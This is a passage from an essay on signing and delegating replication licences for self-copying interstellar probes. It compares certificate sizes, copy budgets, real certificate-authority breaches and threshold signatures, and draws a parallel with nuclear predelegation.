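| Compact scheme in use today | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 2.3 kilobytes | 0.48 megabytes |
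| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 126 kilobytes | 26 megabytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 189 kilobytes | 39 megabytes |

The names, dates and limits add little to a certificate's size. In *Towards Minimal Certificates for Federated Space Public Key Infrastructure*, Roşu and Graur measured a 3,894-byte certificate that used ML-DSA-44, a smaller relative of ML-DSA-65. Only 152 of those bytes were neither key nor signature. At that rate, 24 certificates would need less than 4 kilobytes for everything except keys and signatures.

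A probe could easily store any of these chains. The largest would fill about one thirty-thousandth of a single blueprint memory in Freitas's design, and an ordinary computer could check all 5,000 signatures in seconds. The parent can copy the chain into the child without using the radio. Even at one bit per second, the 24-link SLH-DSA chain would take two and a half weeks to transmit.

The origin could use both schemes at once without making the chain too large, and require both signatures to be valid in case mathematicians break one of the schemes over the millennia. Roşu and Graur describe a format that does this with one current scheme and one quantum-resistant scheme. By our arithmetic, 24 links with both ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-128s would take 316 kilobytes.

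Names can take up more space than signatures if they grow longer with each link. Tuecke's rule forms each new name by adding a part to the signer's name, so a name records the holder's whole ancestry. If each part took 8 bytes, the names of signers and holders in a 5,000-link chain would add up to 200 megabytes, five times as much as the SLH-DSA keys and signatures. Fixed-length serial numbers would avoid this growth without losing the ancestry, which the order of the certificates already records.

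A longer chain is more fragile. One wrong bit in a certificate invalidates every licence below it, so a probe should store several copies of the chain. The chain also depends on the conduct of everyone who signed it, however few bytes it takes up.

Complexity is probably a bigger problem than size. Roşu and Graur cite an analysis of 11 million X.509 certificates in which 21.5 per cent broke the format's syntax rules, though major software libraries still accepted some of these. They propose a minimal profile with a fixed set of fields. They also tested C509, a simpler format that the internet's standards body is developing. It made conventional certificates about 40 per cent smaller but saved only around 200 bytes on quantum-resistant ones. C509's main advantage for a probe would be simpler checking software, which matters because a fix would take decades or centuries to reach a distant star.

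### The root public key in the child

Cooper's procedure assumes that the verifier already trusts the root public key because it arrived by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure", meaning a route other than the certificates themselves. The origin's engineers install the key in the first probes at home, and each parent probe's factory then writes it into the child's memory.

No signature can protect the installation of the root key. If a parent installs a false one, the child's verifier will run every check correctly and accept licences from whoever holds the matching private key. The origin could put its name and public key in a certificate signed with the root key itself, but Cooper notes that such a certificate proves only that its maker holds both halves of the key pair. An impostor could make an equally valid one. Each link in the chain of signatures therefore also depends on a parent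 having built its child's verifier honestly.

Accidental damage is much less dangerous. A child with a few wrong bits in its root key would almost certainly reject every licence, and so never make a copy, because nobody would have the private key that matches the garbled one.

The origin can make deliberate replacement of the root public key easier to detect by placing the key on the instruction tape, where the design hash covers it. Any honest machine that could read the child's memory would then notice a different key. But the parent runs the first check, and the child runs the next one on hardware that the parent made, so an independent check would require a third machine to inspect the child physically. Sending the child a genuine licence to see whether it worked wouldn't be enough, because Cooper's rules allow a verifier to hold several root keys, and a dishonest parent could install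 a false key alongside the true one.

The child could also listen for the origin's own broadcasts and compare the key it receives with the one in its memory. This is a better test than asking the parent, but it still depends on the parent, which built the antenna and told the child which star to point it at.

### What space agencies have built so far

Spacecraft operators have only begun to use certificates. Roșu and Graur (2025) report in *Delegated Certificate Validation for Federated Space Public Key Infrastructure* that the main space standards still limit key management to symmetric cryptography, in which both sides share a secret key. Sharing keys this way becomes unwieldy when many agencies and companies work together, as in NASA's Artemis crewed Moon programme.

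The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on technical standards, has designed a shared authority called the Intergovernmental Certification Authority. Each agency would keep its own root key. The shared authority would act as a bridge, exchanging certificates with the agencies' authorities so that a spacecraft from one agency could check a certificate from another. Agencies that preferred not to run their own authority could get certificates directly from the shared one.

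Progress has been slow. Shames (2024), in *SEA Resolution*, asked CCSDS to publish the design as an Orange Book, its label for an experimental specification. Howard Weiss of the engineering company Parsons, who worked on the document, wrote that the group had planned a full recommended practice but changed its plan because there was "little momentum from the other Agencies". In the same email exchange, Shames (2024) explained that a single agency can propose an Orange Book without the two independent prototypes that CCSDS requires for its directly usable standards. A final version would have to wait until several agencies agreed on one solution. Charles Sheehe, the NASA engineer who submitted the draft, expected that after publication he would have to look for resources to implement the system.

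CCSDS has since published the experimental version, and we know of no later step towards a full standard. At a European Space Agency conference in November 2025, Roșu and Graur still called certificate checking an open problem for spacecraft that have limited contact and must trust several agencies. *Efficient PKI Design for Secure Communication and Collaboration in Space Networks* proposes to ease the problem by passing compact revocation data from one spacecraft to the next, so that a verifier doesn't have to contact a central server. Probes could spread revocations in the same way.

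A probe fleet would have a simpler structure than the agencies' system, because all its authority comes from one origin and it needs no bridge between rivals. Root keys are easier for the agencies to handle, because their engineers can install them on the ground and inspect the hardware before launch, whereas most probes would come from factories no engineer had ever visited.

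## How much power a delegated key gives its holder

The power of a delegated key is the set of licences that honest verifiers would accept from it and from every key below it. The origin's intentions for the key and the holder's plans don't affect this set, because a verifier checks only signatures and the limits written beside them.

A delegated key's power includes licences that nobody has signed yet. Suppose the origin certifies a regional station, R, for design H at 50 named stars until the year 9000, and lets R certify other keys. R's power then covers every licence for design H at those stars before 9000, whether R signs it itself, leaves the signing to a probe, or creates a new key to sign it. Even if R is expected to issue only a hundred licences, a thief who took its key could sign more.

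A stolen key matters mainly because it works on machines that the thief doesn't control. A captured factory whose verifier no longer works can build anything without a licence. But it still needs valid signatures to use uncompromised factories at other stars, or to start up a child whose verifier still works.

### What a verifier can check

A probe can check some limits, including the depth, design hash and region, from the chain alone or with little else. It can also check the dates if its clock is reliable.

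A limit on the number of copies is harder to check. The verifier would need a record of every other licence signed by the same key and all the keys below it, but it normally has only its own chain.

Other limits depend on facts about the world. A licence may specify that child 7 follows design H, and the verifier can hash the tape to confirm that its instructions are correct, but the hash doesn't confirm that the machine itself matches the design. A parent could load the correct tape into a child with an extra transmitter or a crippled verifier and still sign for it, so the signature proves only that the parent vouched for the child.

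| Limit | What the verifier needs besides the chain | What a dishonest signer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Nothing | Nothing, if the verifier counts every link |
| Design hash | The tape on board | Build hardware that differs from the tape |
| Region | Its own position | Deceive the verifier's sensors |
| Dates | The correct time | Reset the clock |
| Number of copies | All other licences from the same key and the keys below it | Sign too many and show each verifier only one |
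| Match between child and design | An inspection of the child | Sign a false statement |

### Why a depth limit doesn't limit numbers

A depth limit doesn't restrict how many children each key can license, so the same limit can allow very different populations. A limit of 13 generations allows 16,382 copies if every key licenses two children, and about 11 trillion if every key licenses ten. Honest verifiers would accept every chain in either population, because none exceeds the limit.

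Ellery's shrinking tail of memory cells caps the population if each machine keeps to its quota in every round, because the parent's capacity runs down along with that of its descendants. Signing a certificate doesn't reduce the signer's authority, so certificates could impose the same cap only if each probe had some way of using up its own authority as it signed.

Ellery calculates the population as

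P = (1 + r)^i

where r is the number of offspring that each machine makes in a generation and i is the number of generations. The 1 is there because the parent survives and keeps copying. With two offspring, the population triples each time, and after 13 generations it is 3^13, or about 1.6 million, slightly above the 1.5 million that Ellery was aiming for. The oldest machine makes the most offspring. Over 24 generations, the first probe builds 48 children itself.

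Ellery's paper gives a population of 424 billion for those 24 generations, but his formula gives 3^24, or about 282 billion. The larger figure is probably not a misprint, since Universe Today quotes it from another of his articles. We can reproduce it by adding up the populations after every generation, 1 + 3 + 9 and so on up to 3^24, which comes to 423.6 billion. But each of those populations already includes the older machines, so the sum counts them repeatedly.

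The mistake doesn't weaken Ellery's argument, because 282 billion is still more than one probe for each of the 100 billion stars that Wiley assumes. But a lineage needs a 25th generation to pass 400 billion, so its longest chain would have one more certificate.

Even a depth limit is easy to get wrong in practice. In *path length constraint* (2025), blaufish warns that X.509's exemption for renewals under the same name is one way round the limit. The software that checks the limit may also contain errors. A correction to *crypto/x509*, the certificate-checking part of Google's BoringSSL cryptographic library, adds a test chain that breaks a depth limit. The old code missed the violation because it ignored the limit stated in a same-name certificate, so that limit did nothing to reduce the key's power.

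### How a key can overspend its copy budget

The obvious way to limit the number of probes is to write a copy budget into each certificate and make every signer divide its budget among its children. A key with a budget of 1,000 that licenses two children uses two copies and can divide the remaining 998 between them, for example by giving each child 499.

A dishonest key holder could instead license 50 children and give each a budget of 998. Each child's chain would show a budget of 1,000 followed by one of 998. An honest holder that made two children and gave one of them the entire remaining budget would produce the same sequence, so every chain verifies. Together, the 50 children and the copies they may license total 49,950, almost fifty times the original budget.

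Each child can do the same, creating 50 children with a budget of 996 each. The fifth generation could contain 312.5 million probes, all with valid chains and a stated budget of 990. When verifiers check one chain at a time, a copy budget limits only the number of generations, and this one would last for 500 because it falls by only two per generation.

A dishonest probe could also label all 50 of its licences "child 1", and each child would find nothing wrong with its own. Blaufish notes that an attacker who has taken over a certificate authority might similarly reuse old serial numbers for new certificates, to leave fewer traces in the authority's records.

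Comparing any two of these chains would expose the fraud. Two children with 998 copies each already account for 1,998 probes, including themselves, and the signatures show that the same key licensed both. If stars are about as dense as they are near the Sun, at 0.004 per cubic light year, the 50 nearest stars lie within about 14 light years of the parent. If every child broadcast its certificate on arrival, any two could compare budgets within 30 years, long before a slow builder finished its first copy.

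This works only if the children broadcast. A child that receives no broadcasts can't tell whether it has no siblings, its siblings broke down on the way, or the parent built them not to broadcast. A signing module that stops after a set number of signatures would prevent the fraud, as long as the holder can't tamper with it.

The time it takes to build a probe also limits the damage a cheat can do. A factory that needs 500 years for each probe, as in Freitas's design, would take 25,000 years to build 50 children. At the pace Ellery expects, perhaps three years per copy, it would take 150 years. A slow builder could still do great damage if other factories obey its key, because it could radio licences to all of them and have them build at the same time.

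The origin could instead limit the number of copies at each star, as it would if it signed a separate licence for each star before launch. If R's certificate names 50 stars and allows two copies at each, the region can't exceed 100 copies as long as the factory at every star keeps an accurate record of what it has built. A captured factory could still exceed the limit at its own star, but its surplus copies would need licences for other stars, where honest machines would have their own records.

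### The least authority that avoids waiting

Under the principle of least authority, an old rule in computer security, each part of a system should have only the power it needs for its job. The probes in a region must keep copying themselves until they can hear from home, so they need enough authority for the copies they will make in one round-trip time. With less, they would have to stop and wait. The calculation below is ours.

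Suppose that a region at distance d starts with one probe and that its population doubles every 600 years, the time for one flight and one construction in the earlier example. The round trip takes 2d years, so by the time an answer arrives, the population could be

2^(2d/600).

The number of stars in reach sets a ceiling, if the origin wants about one probe per star. The frontier advances 10 light years every 600 years, so in 2d years it covers a radius of d/30 light years. With 0.004 stars per cubic light year, the sphere contains

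0.004 × (4/3)π × (d/30)^3

stars. The region needs whichever of the two numbers is smaller.

| Distance from the origin | Round-trip time | Population from doubling alone | Stars in reach | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 10 | 620 | About 10 copies |
| 3,000 light years | 6,000 years | 1,000 | 17,000 | About 1,000 copies |
| 5,000 light years | 10,000 years | 100,000 | 78,000 | About 78,000 copies |
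| 10,000 light years | 20,000 years | 11 billion | 620,000 | About 600,000 copies |

Up to about 4,800 light years, copying speed is the limit, and the necessary authority doubles with every 300 light years of distance. Beyond that, the limit is the supply of stars, and doubling the distance multiplies the necessary authority by eight.

These numbers are rough. A region on the frontier has settled stars behind it, so it may need only half of the larger figures. But it would also need a reserve in case the origin's reply was lost and the request had to be sent again. At a distance of 1,000 light years, that means enough authority for 4,000 years, or about 100 copies instead of 10.

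Fast construction increases the number of copies that need authority far more. If a copy takes three years to build after a flight of 100 years, a generation lasts 103 years. Probes in a region 1,000 light years away could then go through 19 generations before an answer arrived, and they would need authority for about 120,000 copies, compared with 10 for the slow builders in the first row.

The origin could grant less authority and accept some delay. At 1,000 light years, half the authority would leave the region idle for the last 600 years of each 2,000-year exchange, or 30 per cent of the time, because the final doubling produces half of the copies. At 10,000 light years, half the authority would last almost 16,000 of the 20,000 years, leaving the region idle for about a fifth of the time.

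The origin can't give a region enough authority for its honest work without also giving enough to anyone who steals the region's key. News of a theft takes at least d years to reach the origin, and an order to stop takes another d years to come back. Authority that is just enough to keep the region busy for 2d years is therefore also enough to keep the thief busy until the order arrives.

The thief collects more the longer the theft goes undiscovered, because the origin will keep sending new allowances as long as it believes the region is honest. If only the chain enforces the allowance, he can also exceed it by using the trick with the 50 children.

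A nearer supervisor could more quickly stop a holder who misuses a key. A station 100 light years from a slow builder can answer its request for a signature before the copy is finished, so the builder needs no signing allowance. The station still needs one because it is far from the origin, and someone in the region must hold enough authority for all of the region's legitimate work.

### TURKTRUST: an ordinary customer with the power of an authority

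Certificate authorities on the internet have already given away more signing power than they intended. In August 2011, TURKTRUST, a Turkish company that signs certificates for websites, mistakenly gave two customers intermediate certificates instead of ordinary ones. An ordinary certificate vouches for particular websites and can't certify anything else. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) explains that an intermediate certificate carries the full authority of the company, so either customer could have created a certificate for any website.

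The difference was in the yes-or-no field that separates a delegation from a licence. TURKTRUST had a test system with two certificate templates that set the field to "yes". Mert Ozarar, who worked at the company, writes in *A few technical details about the case by TURKTRUST* (2013) that it loaded these templates onto its live system, which used them to issue certificates to the two customers on 8 August. Two days later, a request for a missing template caused an error. Staff fixed the fault by restoring the correct set of templates, but nobody noticed the two certificates.

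One customer asked TURKTRUST to revoke its certificate before using it. The other put its certificate on a webmail server, where an ordinary certificate would have been enough. On 6 December 2012, that customer moved the certificate and its key to a firewall set up to inspect encrypted traffic by posing as the sites that users visit. The same day, the firewall signed a certificate for Google's domains. Ozarar suggests that it did so automatically once it had a key that could sign certificates, and says the available data contain no evidence of a dishonest purpose.

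Verifiers had no reason to reject the certificate, because the signatures were genuine, the field was set to "yes", and nothing in the chain restricted the customer to its own domain. Google's browser, Chrome, blocked it anyway on 24 December. The likely reason, given in a reader's comment below Google's announcement, is that Chrome has a record of who issues Google's real certificates. That record came from outside the chain and protected only the sites it covered.

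Misuse seems to have been small. Zeek (2013), a network-monitoring project, searched its records of the certificates that users at its monitored sites had encountered since February and found neither of the two intermediate certificates. Yet for 16 months one customer held a key it could have used to impersonate any site on the web. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Michael Coates of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worried that the private keys "were not kept as secure as would be expected for intermediate certificates". A customer who thinks its key is ordinary has little reason to give it the extra protection an intermediate key needs.

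TURKTRUST then added a check that compares each new certificate with the policy for its type. Rick Andrews, replying to Ozarar on an industry mailing list, pointed out that if the test templates ever returned to the live system, the faulty certificates would match the faulty policy and pass. He proposed an alarm for every certificate with the field set to "yes", regardless of the template. A probe's signing module could likewise treat any new delegation as exceptional, since most of its signatures should only permit single copies.

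### DigiNotar: genuine signatures on false statements

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated the breach for the Dutch government and reported in *Black Tulip* that the intruder reached the protected part of the network on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder used DigiNotar's keys without taking them out of their protective hardware. The investigators identified 531 false certificates under 53 site or common names and warned that the list was incomplete.

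One of the certificates covered Google's domains. For weeks, somebody used it to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

DigiNotar should have signed certificates only for applicants with a right to the names in them. Browsers rely on the authority to check who owns google.com, and the chain contained no error that a browser could have found. Limiting DigiNotar to Dutch domains would have stopped the attack on Google's users, but the intruder could still have signed false certificates for Dutch sites. Likewise, a region limit would restrict a captured probe's signing authority to its own stars, but the probe could still sign false licences there.

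Nobody could count the false certificates, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering. They also found serial numbers on several servers that matched none of the company's records. The software may have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Since nobody could tell the genuine certificates from the false ones, the rules required DigiNotar to revoke all those from the affected authorities. The attack led to the company's bankruptcy, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

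An origin that discovered a regional key had been captured would face the same choice: revoke the key and cut off every honest probe below it, or leave the false licences in force. At 10,000 light years, there might be hundreds of thousands of honest probes. DigiNotar's customers could buy new certificates from another company, but the probes would have to wait for a new chain from someone their verifiers trusted.

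### Storm-0558: a limit that the verifier didn't check

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations using a stolen Microsoft key. The key signs tokens, which are statements that the bearer has logged in as a particular user. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, links the group to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

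Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it should never have opened government or company mailboxes. Microsoft had also planned to retire it in March 2021, so it shouldn't have been signing new tokens in 2023. But a fault in the verifiers let the key's holder open practically any Exchange Online mailbox.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains the fault. In 2018, the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise public keys in one place. It instructed developers in its documentation to check which kind of account each key could sign for, but the library it supplied checked only the signature. When the mail developers switched to the shared list of keys in 2022, they assumed that the library performed both checks. From then on, a valid consumer signature was enough to open an enterprise mailbox.

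The retirement date failed for a similar reason. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to the procedure. No alarm warned staff about old keys, and the verifiers kept accepting the 2016 key because nobody had removed it.

The tokens had passed every check the mail system made. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written to flag unusual mailbox access. As with TURKTRUST, the warning came from someone who knew what normal use looked like.

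The Microsoft case is a close match for probes because it doesn't depend on the web's practice of giving every authority power over every site. Microsoft had divided its keys by purpose, much as an origin would divide them by region or design, but one omitted comparison made the division ineffective. The origin can reduce the risk of such an omission by testing the verifier before launch with chains that each break a single limit, as the BoringSSL test does for depth. Every child would inherit any omission not caught in testing, along with the rest of the verifier.

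## Who holds the signing key: every probe, a regional authority or a group

A region needs enough signing authority to keep its probes busy for one round trip, but the origin can choose which machines hold it. It can give every probe a key, put one key in a regional station, or divide a key among several machines so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. In their catalogue of replicator designs, Freitas and Merkle ask whether one source can take complete control of a replicator or several must cooperate. They consider local control more robust and adaptable, but would probably choose central control for safety.

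### One region under three arrangements

Our example is a region of 50 stars, about 14 light years in radius and 1,000 light years from the origin, with one probe at each star. We did the arithmetic for this region ourselves.

If every probe holds a key, none has to wait for a signature from elsewhere. But a thief can steal the key from any of the 50 probes and sign licences that uncompromised probes elsewhere will accept. A narrow certificate can confine the damage to a small part of the region. If one probe is destroyed, only its own line stops.

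With a single signing station at the centre of the region, the origin has only one machine to protect. However, a probe at the edge waits 29 years for a signature. If it takes three years to build a copy and requests the signature when it starts building, it still loses up to 26 years on each copy. Anyone who captures the station can sign for the whole region. If an accident destroys the station, licensing stops for the 2,000 years it takes to get a replacement certified by the origin.

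Spare stations would let the region keep working if one failed, but each would carry a complete key. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of capturing any given station, the chance of losing at least one complete key from nine stations is 8.6 per cent. A group key avoids this problem because each station holds only a share, and five of the nine must take part in every signature.

| Arrangement | Longest wait for a signature | What thieves can target | What one captured holder yields | If one holder is destroyed |
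|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in every probe | None | 50 keys | One probe's authority | That probe's line stops |
| Key in one station | 29 years | One key | The whole region's authority | Licensing stops for 2,000 years |
| Group of nine at one star | 29 years and a few days | Nine shares | No signatures | Licensing continues |
| Group of nine at nine stars | About 60 years | Nine shares | No signatures | Licensing continues |

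### How a group signs without assembling its key

In a threshold signature scheme, n machines hold shares of one private key. Any t of them, called a quorum, can sign, but fewer can't. Most schemes create the shares using Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose the private key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to sign. The method hides the key in a line, such as y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. The three shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can work out the line from their shares and so find the key, but a single share is consistent with every possible key. A quorum of five needs a curve with terms up to x⁴, because five points are needed to determine it.

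Holders 1 and 2 could recover the key by computing 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, but then a single machine would have the complete key. Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, let them avoid this because the key enters the signature only through multiplication and addition. A single signer picks a random, single-use number r. It hashes the message with the public key and a one-way encoding of r to get a number c, then publishes r + c × key.

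Suppose holder 1 picks the random number 4, holder 2 picks 9, and c is 5. Holder 1 sends 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104, and holder 2 sends 9 − 5 × 13 = −56. The total is 48. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 13 would get the same answer, since 13 + 5 × 7 = 48. The random numbers hide the shares. Real schemes use numbers of about 76 digits and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so the size of an answer reveals nothing about the shares.

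*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a practical version of threshold signing.

1. Before any signing, a trusted dealer creates the key and distributes the shares. Alternatively, the holders generate the shares together, so that the complete key never exists in one place.
2. Each holder that will take part makes two random numbers for one-time use and sends one-way encodings of them to a coordinator, which has no secrets of its own.
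3. The coordinator sends every participant the proposed message and the full set of encodings.
4. Each participant checks the message and combines its two random numbers in a way that depends on this message and this set of signers. This blocks a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. It then computes its part of the signature and deletes the random numbers.
5. The coordinator adds the parts together and checks the total against the group's public key.

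The group produces an ordinary Schnorr signature, so a distant probe can check it without knowing that a group signed. The group needs only one certificate in the chain. But the signature doesn't show which holders took part, so anyone investigating a bad licence would need the holders' own records.

Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check what they sign, so that the coordinator can't get a signature on anything it likes. To check a replication licence, holders need information of their own. If they all accept the same false report from a captured probe, the group will produce a valid licence, just as DigiNotar's equipment produced valid certificates for its intruder. Holders must also never reuse a random number when signing, because this can reveal their share of the key. A probe could easily reuse one after restoring an old copy of its memory to recover from a fault.

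### Refreshing the shares

Over thousands of years, a thief might collect five shares one at a time. The holders can prevent this by changing their shares regularly while keeping the same key.

In the small example, the key is the line's height at x = 0. The holders can add any line through the origin without changing that height. If they add y = 4x, the shares become 14, 21 and 28, which lie on the line y = 7 + 7x, so the key is still 7. A thief who stole share 1 before the change and share 2 afterwards would have 10 and 21 and calculate a key of −1.

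No single machine should choose the added line, because it could then update stolen shares. Instead, each holder chooses a random line through zero and privately sends every other holder the line's height at that holder's position. Each holder then adds the numbers it receives to its share and deletes the old share. A quorum can also give a new machine a point on the current line, so the group can replace failed members without a new certificate from the origin.

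Refreshing protects against a thief who copies a share and leaves, but not against one who still controls the machine, because that machine receives the new share too. The other holders must identify the compromised machine and exclude it from the refresh. Holders must also delete their old shares, since five shares from the same period still reveal the key, however long ago that period ended.

### Group signatures that resist quantum computers

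Connolly and colleagues note that FROST doesn't resist quantum computers, so a key meant to last thousands of years needs another scheme. De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026), in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*, review the candidates and find that most are hard to divide among several signers. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA aren't sums, so signers can't each compute a part and add the parts together. One method works for a related kind of hash-based key, but a trusted dealer must set it up and reserve different one-time keys for each possible set of signers. A five-of-nine group has 126 such sets. In schemes based on operations called group actions, the signers have to work one after another.

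ML-DSA does use sums, but a signer has to discard any attempt that falls outside a set range, because such an attempt could reveal something about the key. A group must make that decision together without any member seeing a rejected attempt. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, gives a method for doing this in groups of up to six, and ordinary ML-DSA verifiers accept the resulting signatures. On average, signing takes two rounds of messages in preparation and four more afterwards. Another scheme in the paper's comparison works for groups of any size but needs 23 or 79 rounds after preparation, depending on the settings.

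In *TALUS*, Kao and Chang (2026) present a scheme that lets a group of any size sign in two rounds after preparation, provided that n is at least 2t − 1. A five-of-nine group just meets this condition. But each signature leaks a little information, so the group must replace its key after about 16,000 signatures. At 1,000 light years, a region that needs 10 copies per round trip would take a very long time to reach that limit. At 5,000 light years, a group that signed all 78,000 licences itself would use up five keys in one round trip, and the origin would have to certify each in advance. The security that Kao and Chang can prove without relying on a model of the leak is also well below the level they aim for.

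These schemes are still new. NIST (2026) has invited teams to submit threshold schemes for evaluation, and its list includes FROST and several versions of ML-DSA. In autumn 2026 it was still holding preview talks and had not confirmed deadlines for complete submissions.

A simpler design than threshold signatures may suit probes better. The group's certificate could list nine ordinary public keys and require valid signatures from any five. This works with every signature scheme, including SLH-DSA, and shows who signed. It takes more space, but a probe could easily store a chain of 24 such links with SLH-DSA, which would fill about 950 kilobytes. But threshold signatures make it easier to replace members, because the group's public key stays the same. With a list, five current members would have to certify a new list, which adds a link to the chain.

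### How far apart the holders should be

Each round of messages takes as long as a signal needs to cross the group. At the density of stars near the Sun, nine neighbouring systems fit in a sphere about 16 light years across. The table shows how long signing could take if the holders broadcast directly to one another, counting from when every holder has the request and any preparation is complete.

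| Method | Rounds | Holders across 16 light years | Holders across 10 light hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate signatures | 1 | 16 years | 10 hours |
| FROST, or Kao and Chang's scheme | 2 | 32 years | 20 hours |
| Celi and colleagues' scheme, for up to six holders | 4 on average | 64 years | 40 hours |
| Scheme with 23 or 79 rounds | 23 or 79 | 370 or 1,260 years | 10 or 33 days |

FROST's first round doesn't involve the message, so the holders could complete it in advance and save 16 years. They could lose that time again if a holder failed, because FROST needs valid parts from every holder chosen for an attempt. The others may wait years to learn that one has stopped working. With separate signatures, a probe can ask all nine holders and use the first five replies.

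A probe that builds slowly can absorb such delays, but one that builds a copy in three years would lose up to 57 years per copy, making each generation about 50% longer.

Nine holders in one planetary system can sign within days, but an attacker who controls that system can reach all of them, and a nearby stellar explosion could destroy them together. If the holders are spread among different stars, an attacker who travels at a tenth of light speed needs decades for each journey, so the holders could refresh their shares between captures. Distance protects them less against a radio attack, because one broadcast could take over all nine in 16 years if they run the same faulty software.

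### Nine holders with one parent

A group of nine with a quorum of five stops working when it loses five members. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of failing during some period, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly five is

126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five machines out of nine. Adding the much smaller chances of losing six or more gives about 1.2 in 100 million.

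Suppose one parent built all nine, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they inherited a flaw that disables them together. This risk is about 82,000 times the calculated chance of losing the quorum through separate failures, and making the group larger would not reduce it. A flaw that led all nine to approve improper licences would be worse, because the group would keep working and every verifier would accept its signatures.

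The origin can reduce this risk by choosing holders from different lines of descent. Suppose three parents each build three holders, and each parent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on a disabling flaw. If one family is flawed, the other six holders are still enough. The group fails if two families are flawed, or if one is and at least two of the other six holders break down separately. The chance of failure is about 7 in a million, more than a hundred times lower than with one parent. Two families wouldn't be enough, because one of them would have at least five members, and a flaw in that family would leave too few working holders.

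Probe families that share an ancestor may share its flaws, and every probe descends from the origin's design. The safest signing group would therefore include probes with separately designed hardware and software, even if that meant maintaining several blueprints.

A larger quorum also makes the key harder to misuse but makes the group more likely to lose its ability to sign. A thief needs seven shares to misuse the key of a seven-of-nine group, but the group can no longer sign after losing three holders. If each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of this happening is about 8 in 100,000, thousands of times higher than for a five-of-nine group. A three-of-nine group can still sign after losing six holders, but a thief who captures three can sign anything within the group's authority.

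### Nuclear weapons and the "always/never" dilemma

American presidents faced a similar conflict during the Cold War. They wanted commanders to be able to use nuclear weapons even if a Soviet attack cut them off from Washington, but never to use them without authority. Feaver and Geers call this the "always-never dilemma" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, and write that a third demand, for strict civilian control, made it harder.

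In May 1957, President Eisenhower approved a policy of predelegation, which authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an emergency left no time for the president or his successor to decide. Burr (2001), who published the detailed instructions for the National Security Archive, reports that Eisenhower had officials tighten the wording to prevent the weapons from being used by accident or because of misinformation. The instructions listed the kinds of major attack that would justify a nuclear response. The authority ended once communication with the president became possible again. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had not shown them to anyone else.

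Some of the limits resembled those in a certificate. A draft from February 1957, summarized on the website The President and the Bomb, restricted commanders to the weapons and military targets that were "necessary" and required an immediate report to the president. But the commander decided what was necessary. Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, but the instructions Burr published covered attacks already under way. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, reportedly passed his authority on to subordinates because they often lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii.

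In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that kept a crew from using a weapon without a code from higher command. Feaver and Geers point out that such locks conflict with predelegation, because a commander who must act when communication fails needs everything required to give a valid order, and can therefore "make an unauthorized use look authorized" to those below. The holder of a delegated signing key can do the same. A group key reduces the danger because no single holder has everything needed to sign.

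According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders had predelegated nuclear authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976. No commander is known to have misused it. That is weak evidence that delegation is safe, because the nuclear attack the policy was meant for never happened.

The comparison fails in three ways. Eisenhower delegated for emergencies that might last hours or days, and a president could retake control once communications returned, but a timely order can never reach probes 1,000 light years away. Eisenhower also knew his commanders and asked the Pentagon to brief them on his intentions, while the origin would depend on machines built by other machines. Finally, a licensed probe may itself receive signing authority, whereas a nuclear weapon can't create new commanders.

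The consequences of failure also differ. If American commanders couldn't respond to an attack, the country might lose a war, and an enemy who expected this might be more willing to start one. If a group of probes can't sign, copying in the region pauses until the origin replies. That pause is easier to accept than a failure to respond would have been for Eisenhower, unless a rival is expanding nearby or the origin has died out. The origin therefore has good reason to choose a larger quorum, even though the group will more often be unable to sign.

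## Keys that can sign only a set number of times

Dividing a key among several holders makes it harder to misuse, but a quorum of them can still sign any number of licences. An ordinary signing key is only a number, so anyone who has it can copy it and use it without limit. Morimae, Poremba and Yamakawa (2023), in *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures*, give the example of Alice, who lends her signing key to her colleague Bob while she is on leave. Bob can keep signing after she returns, or secretly sell the key.

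If a key ran out after a set number of signatures, the origin could enforce a copy budget without comparing certificates from different stars. Cryptographers have proposed several such keys. Those that rely on software alone fail against a dishonest holder, and the others need either hardware the holder can't open or a quantum state nobody can copy.

### A fixed stock of one-time keys

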